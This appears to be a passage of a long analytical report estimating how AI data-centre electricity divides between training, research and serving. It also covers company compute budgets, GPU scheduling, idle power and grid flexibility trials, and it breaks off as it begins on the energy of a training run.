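The figure for working power has little effect on serving's share. The laboratory's model uses 70% of rated power, or 7 kilowatts, which would give averages of 6 kilowatts for training machines and 3 kilowatts for serving machines, and a serving share of 60%. The share depends much more on how busy the serving machines are and how much power they draw when idle. At 40% utilisation, which the laboratory assumed in its previous edition, each serving machine would average 4.4 kilowatts and the share would rise from 59% to 66%. If the operator instead kept utilisation at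 20% but left the servers in a more active state, so that they idled at 5 kilowatts, the share would be 71%. However, companies can run inference on older or smaller hardware. If each serving machine had half the rated power of a training machine but otherwise behaved the same way, the share would be 41%.

By the same conversion, inference's 70% share of Meta's power capacity for machine learning becomes about 52% of the electricity. This is only a rough guide, because Meta's inference machines may have been much busier than the 20% used here. If they were as busy as the training machines, the share would stay at 70%.

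If McKinsey's gigawatts also refer to capacity, converting them to electricity use would put inference at about 30% of AI's electricity in 2025 and 41% in 2030. Inference would then still use less electricity than training several years after overtaking it in capacity. To reach half the electricity in 2030, the serving machines would need a utilisation of about 42%. Operators have a strong financial reason to raise utilisation, since idle accelerators earn nothing, but there are no public data on how much they have raised it.

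There is a similar problem with the Berkeley laboratory's 65%. Smith and colleagues describe it as a share of power draw, which over a year amounts to a share of electricity. But they use it to average the utilisation of training and inference servers, and the right weight for that average is a share of rated power. If Omdia's split is really one of rated power, inference's share of the electricity is lower. With working power at 70% of rated power, the laboratory's formula puts a training server's average draw at 60% of its rated power. It puts an inference server's at about 28% in 2024, assuming that utilisation climbs steadily from 10% in 2014 to 20% in 2030. Then:

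inference: 0.65 × 0.28 ≈ 0.18

training: 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21

Inference would have used about 46% of AI servers' electricity in 2024 and would use 67% by 2030 under the lower figures, compared with 65% and 80% under the higher ones. The laboratory's description fits the higher figures better, but the way it uses the numbers fits the lower ones. The choice could determine whether inference already accounted for more than half of the electricity in 2024.

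### Inference that no customer asked for

The 100-server example counts all work on the 25 training machines as training. In practice, some of them would run inference for reinforcement learning or to prepare training data. Some of the 75 serving machines would also handle requests from the company's own staff, who use models to write code or analyse experiments.

No one has published industry-wide measurements of these uses, so the amounts below are invented to show their effect. In this example, reinforcement learning uses 30% of the training machines' electricity, and 70% of that goes to generating answers. Making and filtering data uses another 10% of the training machines' electricity, and staff use accounts for 10% of the serving machines' electricity.

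| Use | Average power |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 216 kilowatts |
| Inference for the company's own staff | 24 kilowatts |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | 36 kilowatts |
| Generating and filtering training data | 17 kilowatts |
| All other training and experiments | 117 kilowatts |
| Total | 410 kilowatts |

Inference's share depends on which uses are counted, although the company's electricity bill stays the same. The share is 53% if only customer use is counted. Adding staff use brings it back to 59%, and adding the inference done during training raises it to 71%.

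The definition of training can change the share even more. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's carbon footprint, notes that some estimates cover a single training run while others include failed runs, searches for good settings and data preparation. Suppose final training runs used 40 of the 117 kilowatts in the last category, and an analyst compared only those 40 with the 240 kilowatts used by the serving machines. Serving would then appear to take 86%. This could be one reason people who compare a finished model's training with its use tend to find that inference uses most of the electricity.

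Published estimates separate inference from training in different ways. Smith and colleagues define inference as responding to users, which would put the answers generated in reinforcement learning under training. Patterson and colleagues sorted Google's jobs by type, so inference jobs that researchers ran probably counted as inference. The choice of definition would have made little difference in 2021, but it would matter more today because reinforcement learning now generates far more text.

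### The best-supported range

The evidence best supports a share of about 45% to 65% for serving in 2024 and 2025. The upper figure is the Berkeley laboratory's assumption for 2024, and the lower figure is what that assumption gives if it refers to rated power. Google's measured 60% and Meta's split after conversion fall within this range, as does McKinsey's 47.5% if its gigawatts measure the power machines actually use. Serving probably took more than half, but the IEA's word "decisively" is hard to justify, since even 65% is less than twice training's share.

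This range is a judgement based on weak evidence, and the true share could lie outside it. McKinsey's figures would put the share near 30% if serving machines are as idle as the Berkeley laboratory assumes. Claims that the share is already 80% or 90% have even less support, because they come from companies' statements about workloads or from comparisons with one training run. Counting the inference done during research and training would raise the whole range by an unknown amount. The share has probably risen since 2025, as both the Berkeley laboratory and McKinsey expect inference to grow faster than training.

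The most useful new evidence would come from several large operators repeating Google's measurement with current data, and sorting electricity by purpose as well as by type of job. Much of the equipment for this already exists. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* describes controllers that monitor the power of individual servers, power units that monitor racks, and meters for whole buildings. Operators could match those readings with their records of which job ran on which machine, and report separate totals for customers, staff, inference inside research and training, and all other training. They would also need to assign idle machines' electricity to whichever group had reserved them. Even one week of such data from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would be better evidence than any current estimate. If the companies won't publish that much, the average power of their serving machines as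 a share of rated power would still help, because it would show whether three-quarters of the machines use closer to 59% or 71% of the electricity.

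## How do AI companies divide their computing between research, training and serving?

Company budgets cover only a few developers and are in dollars rather than kilowatt-hours. But they break down computing by purpose, so "inference" in these budgets mostly means serving.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to inference. For 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the company's computing bill at $16.3 billion, about half of it for research. Research spending grew by about 60% in a year, while the rest of the bill, presumably most of it for serving, roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent less in 2025 but put a larger share into research, with $4.1 billion going to research and $2.7 billion to inference.

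| Company and year | Research computing | Inference and other computing | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | about 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | about 60% |

These estimates rest largely on press reports. The Anthropic split uses reporting by the news site The Information, including figures for 2025 that were still "optimistic" projections in December of that year.

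The two companies' bills also cover different things. Cloud companies sell access to both companies' models. Anthropic pays for the computing when they sell Claude, so its bill includes that work. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the computing when it sold OpenAI's models and passed on 20% of the revenue, so OpenAI's bill probably leaves it out. Epoch AI thinks these machines could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them all as serving would lower research's share in 2025 from 50% to 40%:

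0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 40%

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing is much better evidence of total spending than press reports are. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing added the third quarter, when the expense was $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that publishes data on private companies.

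This expense covers both research and serving, and Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that it includes the cost of training new models. Neither Lorica nor EconoTimes gives a split, and it can't be calculated from the total expense and revenue. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of this expense in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, so the expense was about $5.6 billion.

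In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference, or about 59 cents per dollar of its $4.6 billion revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the company spent on all its computing. Inference must therefore have become cheaper relative to revenue, but the accounts don't show by how much. At 29 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have made up about 61% of computing spending, and at 20 cents, about 42%. Anthropic could therefore have spent most of its computing budget on inference in 2026, or still have spent most of it on research.

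Even a published split would depend on how the company classed inference for free users and for its own staff. Free users pay no subscription, so a company could book the cost of answering them as marketing instead of as a cost of its product. Staff use of its models could count as either research or serving. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, because it would multiply use by 64 in six months, but staff use may already be too large to ignore.

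Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure, want US regulators to ask Anthropic for more information before it sells shares to the public. They object in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that the company does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earns through each. More than 40% of its revenue comes through those companies' cloud marketplaces. Disclosing payments by supplier would also help in estimating electricity use, because the three companies use different chips and run data centres in different places.

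The comparable 2026 figure for OpenAI is a total, not divided between research, training and serving. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Most research computing is not the final training run

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for only a small part of spending on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The rest of the spending went to experiments, artificial training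 data and unreleased models.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of the final runs by the research bill. They allowed for a delay of one quarter between spending and release. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They estimated the cost of each run from the number of calculations it needed:

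cost = calculations / (chip's peak calculations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for each other, so a cost estimate has to include the share of peak speed they achieve. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. On chips with a peak of 989 trillion calculations per second, a hypothetical run of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would cost about $22 million at 25% of peak and $2 an hour. It would cost $12 million at 35% and $1.50, and $56 million at 15% and $3.00. Denain and Wu draw 50,000 random combinations of such values to see how far the result could vary.

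The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because it involves so much inference. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that it achieves 5% to 20% of the chips' peak computing speed, but give 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving this share doubles the estimated cost of the reinforcement learning stage, so the difference matters most for models trained with a lot of it.

The biggest uncertainty for MiniMax is the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final training runs fall to 12.2% of MiniMax's spending on research computing, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This probably understates the share, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the cost of the final runs but had to leave its experiments in the research total. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, so a $51 million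 cost for Hailuo 02 would add 36 percentage points and bring the share to about 48%, just under half.

Z.ai's figure may be too high, because its disclosed bill covers computing bought from other companies but not its own hardware. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. The three companies differ greatly in size, so it is reasonable to expect the same pattern at other developers, though the exact percentages could be quite inaccurate.

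The differences may arise because leading companies have to find out which ideas work, while those behind can copy them. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If the accusation is true, some of the computing behind MiniMax's models was done on machines serving Claude, and would appear in Anthropic's budget as serving.

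These percentages affect any estimate of a model's environmental impact that starts from its final training run. OpenAI's total research spending was about ten times the cost of its final runs, and MiniMax's was more than four times. The multiple for electricity is probably smaller, because experiments involve more failed jobs and waiting than final runs do, and a waiting chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power.

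### Leading laboratories use less than half of the machines

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent half or more of their computing budgets on research in 2025, serving probably took more than half of machine learning's electricity worldwide, because other organisations use most AI chips.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines as a chip's peak speed at simple arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's newest TPUs in the comparison counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates below cover the computing each developer used at the end of 2025, on chips it owned or rented.

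| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | not given |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power each type of Nvidia server needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending and the rental price of chips gave 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to start from a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI wrote the memo for its investors and could have had reasons to understate Anthropic's capacity.

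By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but many had yet to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. On these estimates, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing, and the five developers together "probably" used less than half. The central estimates in the table add up to about 6.2 million, which is 38% of the total if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six. Longer installation times would also reduce the Google and Meta figures, bringing the 51% down, so a combined share under half is likely but not certain.

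Much of the remaining computing goes to cloud customers and recommendation systems, as at Google and Meta. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, but outside customers rent much of the rest. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs were used for recommending posts and adverts. Meta both trains these recommendation systems and runs them to produce trillions of recommendations a day. Other chips run freely available models or belong to smaller developers.

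A simple calculation shows how the two sets of figures fit together. Suppose the five developers have 40% of the machines and use 55% of them for research, while everyone else uses 20% of theirs for research and training:

(0.40 × 0.55) + (0.60 × 0.20) = 34%

This is close to the 35% that the Berkeley laboratory assumes for training on US AI servers in 2024. The 20% is invented, so the match doesn't support either figure, but it does show that some AI laboratories could use much of their computing for research while the fleet as a whole mostly serves users.

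The laboratories may not always hold a minority of the world's AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the computing in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's total kept tripling, a 20% share would become about 40% within two and a half years. The world's balance between research and serving would then depend much more on how these two companies divide their computing.

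### Today's users or the next model

When an AI company uses a chip for research instead of serving users, it gives up immediate revenue. The research earns nothing for months and the experiment may fail, but it could make the next model better or cheaper to run.

Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each and could earn $4 an hour from each by serving users. Moving them all to research for a month of 730 hours gives up $29.2 million in revenue:

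10,000 × 730 × $4 = $29.2 million

The rent is the same either way, so moving the chips to research pays off only if the research is expected to add more than $29.2 million to later profits, after allowing for the chance that it leads nowhere. That threshold is lower when the chips would otherwise have been waiting for requests, because using them for research then loses little revenue. This is why operators' scheduling depends on the time of day. Turning paying customers away can also cost more than the lost sale, since some of them will move to a competitor.

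Companies have a strong reason to keep spending on research because models go out of date quickly. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that moved its research chips to serving could raise its profits for a while, but within a year it might have little that customers wanted to buy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If other developers believe the same, they will be reluctant to cut research even when customers are waiting.

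Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no control over the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models, so it can't move those chips to research when demand falls.

Dividing computing between these uses has been hardest when chips were scarce. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs". OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and others had to wait until it added more chips. A month later, it temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT because of demand.

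Computing was still in short supply in April 2026, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record investment was not buying enough to meet demand. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the number of tokens the world can serve grows three to four times a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. They admit the two are hard to compare, and demand can't outgrow supply for long without higher prices or limits on use.

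Outsiders can tell much more easily when an AI company rations access to its models than when it delays research. Users notice a limit within minutes, but the company has no reason to announce that an experiment had to wait for chips.

Anthropic dealt with its shortage partly by renting more machines, to avoid having to choose between serving its customers and training its next model. It agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, and Anthropic named it as a main reason for the quarter's operating loss.

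### Why spending is a poor guide to electricity

Anthropic told investors that short-term computing costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50%, the $5.0 billion would have bought only as much computing as $3.3 billion does under a long contract. Anthropic's expense rose by about 78% between the second and third quarters, but at that premium its computing would have risen by only about 47%, assuming it paid no premium in the second quarter. Renting an existing site such as Colossus 1 may not add much to the world's electricity use, because the chips were already there and xAI might have kept using them.

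The price of computing also differs between companies. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, so it pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that an hour on one H100-equivalent could cost Google less than half as much as an hour on a comparable rented Nvidia chip. If so, the same budget would buy Google more than twice as much computing, which would probably use a lot more electricity.

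A company's spending on computing can be a poor guide to its power capacity. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025, but by OpenAI's estimate it ended the year with about 74% as much power capacity. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, after incurring most of the year's costs. It also relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are probably cheaper to rent but need about 30% more power than its other chips for the same peak computing speed. Epoch AI also can't rule out a difference in accounting.

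Within one company, the result again depends mostly on utilisation. Take Anthropic's 60:40 split for 2025 and assume that a dollar rents the same hardware for research as for serving. If both sets of machines are equally busy, research uses 60% of the electricity. If research machines run at 80% utilisation and serving machines at 20%, the Berkeley formula puts their average draw at 60% and 30% of rated power, so research's share is:

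(0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 75%

The assumption of 80% utilisation may be too high for research, since experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. At 50% utilisation, research's share of electricity would be 69%. If research machines ran at only 30% and a shortage had pushed serving machines up to 50%, the share would fall to 54%. Research therefore probably used more than half of Anthropic's electricity in 2025, but the budget alone isn't enough to tell whether the share was closer to half or three-quarters.

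## How are training and serving scheduled, and which load can be shifted or paused?

Operators schedule computing jobs mainly by how long each one can wait. They reserve machines for live requests because users expect a reply within seconds. Batch inference, such as transcribing a library of videos, goes into a lower-priority queue because a delay of several hours rarely matters. Interruptible jobs run on machines that would otherwise be idle, and the operator stops them when more urgent work arrives. Developers also use machines left idle at night for their own research.

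### A production scheduler at Alibaba

*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that Alibaba runs on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The scheduler can interrupt low-priority jobs, which include batch work and experimental training, but not high-priority jobs, which include live inference and the training of language models. Cloud companies sell interruptible time, called spot capacity, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, and may give only about 30 seconds' warning before they take a machine back.

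Under the old scheduling rules, the cluster had frequent interruptions and unused GPUs. In October 2024, the eviction rate for spot jobs peaked at 93.5% between 10 a.m. and noon, compared with 2.3% in quiet hours. Yet jobs held only 74% of the cluster's A100 GPUs and 68% of its H800s, while the median wait for a job needing eight GPUs was 4.8 hours.

The new scheduler first forecasts a range of possible demand for high-priority work by splitting each organisation's past GPU use into a trend and repeating cycles. It forecasts each organisation separately because their patterns of use differ. One organisation's demand fell by 35.7% at weekends, while another's had no such weekly pattern.

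The scheduler uses the forecast to set a quota for spot jobs. If high-priority jobs on a hypothetical 10,000-GPU cluster were very unlikely to need more than 7,500 GPUs over the next few hours, the scheduler could offer roughly 2,500 to spot jobs. It then adjusts the quota based on recent evictions and waiting times.

When a high-priority job arrives, the scheduler looks for machines with enough idle GPUs of the right type, scores them and picks the best. If it finds none, it stops the spot jobs that would be least disruptive to interrupt. A new spot job starts only if the quota has room and a suitable machine is free.

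Duan and colleagues report that the system cut evictions of spot jobs by 33% and their waiting times by 44%, and raised the share of GPUs assigned to jobs by up to 22.8%. But an assigned GPU isn't necessarily busy, so these results don't show how much more computing the cluster did or how much electricity it used.

### Why serving needs spare machines

Operators need far more machines for serving at busy times than on average. *MOLT* (2026) compares peak and average load over a week in records of real requests. The peak was 1.7 times the average for a chat service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, 3.0 times for a coding service, and 4.1 times in another dataset, BurstGPT. If an operator kept enough machines running all week for the peak, average load would be 59%, 33% and 24% of capacity. Operators also leave spare capacity, and one platform targets 60% GPU utilisation by default. At 60% utilisation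 during the peak, average load would drop to about 35%, 20% and 15% of capacity.

Autoscaling, in which software adds and removes GPUs as load changes, reduces this waste. But adding capacity takes minutes, while the memory that requests need can change within seconds, so the operator must keep enough copies of the model running to absorb rises too fast for autoscaling.

Sharing machines between models also helps, because their busy periods differ. According to *C2CServe* (2026), the median active model in a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba was idle in 96% of hours, but total demand was smoother than demand for individual models. But a rarely used model may have to reload its parameters when a request arrives, which makes that user wait.

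Daily peaks are predictable. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic kept its daily and weekly pattern over a year, even as the number of models in use rose from under 100 to over 400. A simple forecasting method in *WarmServe* (2025) predicted load peaks with an average accuracy of 92.7%, using readings from previous days and from the past few minutes or hours.

An operator can therefore plan other work for the quiet hours. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek says, in a description republished by the cloud company Atlas Cloud, that it uses all its inference machines for serving during the day and moves some to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its service used at most 278 eight-GPU machines and about 227 on average, which left an average of 18% of the peak number free for other work.

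Switching machines between training and serving adds overhead, because each switch requires starting new software and loading a model. *ROSE* (2026) proposes avoiding this by running reinforcement learning rollouts on the spare capacity of GPUs that are still serving users.

### How busy are serving machines, and what do idle ones draw?

The Berkeley laboratory now assumes that inference utilisation will reach only 20% by 2030, because serving needs spare machines. Experts told Smith and colleagues that serving machines are probably about as busy as the ordinary servers companies run for themselves. The laboratory found no data to confirm this, so it also tests a scenario in which utilisation reaches 30%. Its assumption of 80% for training is uncertain too, and Bizo thinks the average is probably closer to 70%.

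One experiment supports the lower figure for inference. *ROSE* replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs running a small language model and measured an average utilisation of 18.9%. However, utilisation would have been higher if the experiment had used fewer GPUs.

Utilisation measured on a real service is much higher. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports utilisation of 74.8% during the day on weekdays and 61.4% at night on a platform for agents with more than 10,000 GPUs. This may not contradict the laboratory's 20%, which refers to computing intensity, because "GPU utilisation" often means the share of time a chip is running anything, however lightly.

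On the same platform, request counts were a poor guide to electricity use. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU power fell only to 80% of its daytime level. On those figures, a request at night accounted for about 4.5 times as much GPU electricity as one during the day. Machines left on with little work could explain some of the gap. The power readings also cover the whole cluster, which may have been running other work. Heavier requests at night probably don't explain it, because tasks that started automatically probably made up more of the work at night, when people started fewer tasks, and their requests had shorter inputs and outputs than those in tasks that people started.

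The laboratory puts idle power at 20% of rated power. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed this figure but couldn't say whether it holds once customers have installed the servers and chosen their own settings. The laboratory also tests 30%, the figure it uses for conventional servers. Some industry experts suggested 50%, but this is a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

For a server rated at 10 kilowatts, with 20% utilisation and a working power of 7 kilowatts, the laboratory's formula gives these results:

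| Idle power, share of rated power | Average power | Share of electricity used while idle | Saving if all requests go elsewhere but the server stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 kilowatts | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 3.8 kilowatts | 63% | 21% |
| 50% | 5.4 kilowatts | 74% | 7% |

If servers draw 50% of rated power when idle, moving their requests elsewhere saves very little energy unless the operator also switches them off. Idle power also affects forecasts, since raising both idle power and inference utilisation to 30% adds about a fifth to the laboratory's estimate for 2030.

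### Sudden swings and daily cycles

At AI data centres, the servers' power draw repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. Training is especially prone to these swings because its chips pause together to exchange results, save their progress or recover from a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* reports changes of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. The grid's automatic controls adjust power stations over minutes, so they can't keep up, and repeated oscillations can wear out turbine shafts.

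Serving load is smoother than training load because users send requests independently, so most of the second-to-second variation cancels out and mainly the daily cycle remains. The load changes fastest when many people open the same assistant at the start of the working day and its operator brings many machines into use at once.

These differences affect where companies build. Training doesn't need to be near users, so a developer can put it wherever there is enough power. But a site that draws hundreds of megawatts may require new transmission lines and other upgrades across a large part of the grid. Serving sites can be smaller, and companies have more reason to put them near users. If companies spread these sites across regions and time zones, the variations in their load partly cancel out across the grid. They lose this benefit if they serve users from the same huge sites where they train.

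How close servers need to be to users depends on the product. A chatbot takes seconds to write a reply, so a few hundredths of a second of extra network delay make little difference, but they could matter for a voice assistant or a vehicle.

Training and serving also need different batteries. Smoothing the swings in training's power use takes a very fast response but little stored energy, while covering a daily peak in serving takes hours of stored energy, far more than most backup batteries hold. The IEA estimates that data centres could have batteries with a total maximum output of 20 to 25 gigawatts by 2030, but this figure doesn't show how long they could sustain that output.

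### What an operator can pause, slow or move

Training is technically the easiest load to pause because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which holds the model's parameters and the other information needed to resume the run. The operator can also slow the run by limiting each GPU's power or using fewer GPUs. Batch inference can wait in its queue. The operator can't delay live requests, but can send them to a region with spare machines, or to a smaller model that uses less electricity and may give worse answers.

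DeepSeek serves users by day and does more of its training at night. An operator with this schedule may have little training to pause on a hot afternoon, when air conditioning pushes the grid to its peak. The schedule that makes the best use of the chips can therefore leave less flexible load when the grid is short of power.

### Field trials

Emerald AI, which makes software for managing data centres' power use, tested these methods in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. The trial used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*). On two days, the cluster had to meet the local utilities' target of cutting its power by 25% for three hours at peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

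The team gave each job one of four levels of flexibility. The software was not allowed to slow jobs at the strictest level, but could reduce the average speed of the others by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. Within these limits, it chose which jobs to pause, slow or move to fewer GPUs. It met the target on both days. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its limit.

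The conditions were favourable, however. The team chose the jobs, and it had measured in advance how each one responded to less power. The software also left live inference alone, so the other jobs had to absorb the whole cut. In one mix, 14 of the 32 servers ran inference that the software could not slow. If all the servers drew equal power, a 25% cut for the cluster required this from the other 18:

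25% / (18/32) ≈ 44%

If serving used 59% of the electricity, as in the earlier example of a company with 100 servers, everything else would have to cut its power by 61%. If serving used 75%, all other work would have to stop.

A trial in London in December 2025 used a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs. It was harder in some ways, because the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met all of more than 200 power targets over five days. The organisers based the tests on real events. In a re-enactment of a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut its power by 40% in about a minute, or kept it 10% to 40% lower for two to ten hours. National Grid's *UK-first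 trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that critical work continued as normal. But the jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, so the trial did not test live serving.

Williams and colleagues tested serving separately, using traffic from a testing tool, although they call it "live". They used two 60-kilowatt clusters of 80 H100 GPUs each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. They limited the power of the Ashburn GPUs for three hours, and software that routes requests by response time sent about 10% of the traffic to Chicago. The average wait for the first token in Ashburn rose by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. Power in Chicago rose by 3.1 kilowatts, so this kind of shift helps the grid in Virginia but moves some of the electricity use to Illinois.

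NVIDIA, which took part in the trials, also lists tests in Chicago and Portland. Emerald AI led both studies, and its partners would also benefit if data centres could connect to the grid sooner. The London cluster drew less than a thousandth of the power of a 200-megawatt site. The trials are good evidence that software can control a cluster's power quickly and accurately, but much weaker evidence that a large operator would accept the same cuts when paying customers are using its machines.

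### The estimate of 76 gigawatts

Small cuts in electricity use when demand is highest could make room for many more data centres, because the grid is built to meet demand in those few hours and much of its capacity is unused for the rest of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates that the United States could add 76 gigawatts of load without new power stations if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual use.

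They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover 95% of the country's peak load. For each region, they recorded the highest summer and winter demand in those years and treated it as the limit. They then added a constant new load to every hour, counted the energy above the limit, and adjusted the size of the load until this held on average:

energy above the limit in a year / (new load × 8,760 hours) = 0.25%

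The new load totals 76 gigawatts across the regions. If it ran all year, it would use about 666 TWh, more than three times what US data centres used in 2024. Allowing cuts of 0.5% raises the estimate to 98 gigawatts, and allowing 1% raises it to 126.

A cut of 0.25% equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year. In the study, the cuts are spread over about 85 hours, in events averaging 1.7 hours, so the average reduction is about 26%, close to what the Phoenix cluster achieved. But in about 12 of those hours the new load would have to fall by more than half, which is deeper than the cuts in Phoenix or London.

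The study leaves out transmission lines, which may be full even when there are enough power stations. It also ignores limits on how quickly power stations can start up or change their output. Norris and colleagues call the result a first-order estimate and say it doesn't mean the country can avoid building new capacity.

The main economic objection is that idle chips are expensive. *From Barrier to Bridge* calls the estimate optimistic because typical schemes pay customers only $30 to $50 a year for each kilowatt they agree to cut, which is trivial next to the cost of delaying a new model. For ordinary work, though, the payment could be large enough. Suppose a chip and its share of the other equipment draw 2 kilowatts, and the chip could earn $4 an hour:

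lost revenue: 22 hours × $4 = $88 a year

payment: 2 kilowatts × $30 to $50 = $60 to $100 a year

The objection is much stronger for a final training run, because delaying it could hold up a product worth billions of dollars. But final runs are a small part of research computing, so a developer could keep them running and pause some of its experiments instead. An operator could also gain far more from a faster grid connection than from these payments.

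Ostrovsky is sceptical, arguing that data centres would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy. Grid planners also need customers to commit to cutting use. The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke centre that published the estimate, defines load flexibility as a "binding, enforceable commitment" to do so when the utility or grid operator asks. Under that definition, and in the original study, a data centre can also switch to its own batteries or generators. It could then keep every chip running, although diesel or gas generators would add to local air pollution.

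## How much energy does it take to train a model or answer a request?

Training a leading model once takes roughly 100 to 300 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, while a short chatbot reply takes about 0.3 watt-hours. Most such figures are calculated from hardware and speed, because few companies have published measurements. Other requests can use far more energy, and a coding agent task may use several hundred times as much as a short reply.

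### Energy for a training run

An estimate for training usually starts with the number of calculations in the run. Dividing it by the speed the chips achieve gives the number of chip-hours, as in Denain and Wu's cost estimates. The electricity then depends on power and overheads:

electricity = chip-hours × average power per chip × factor for other computing equipment × PUE

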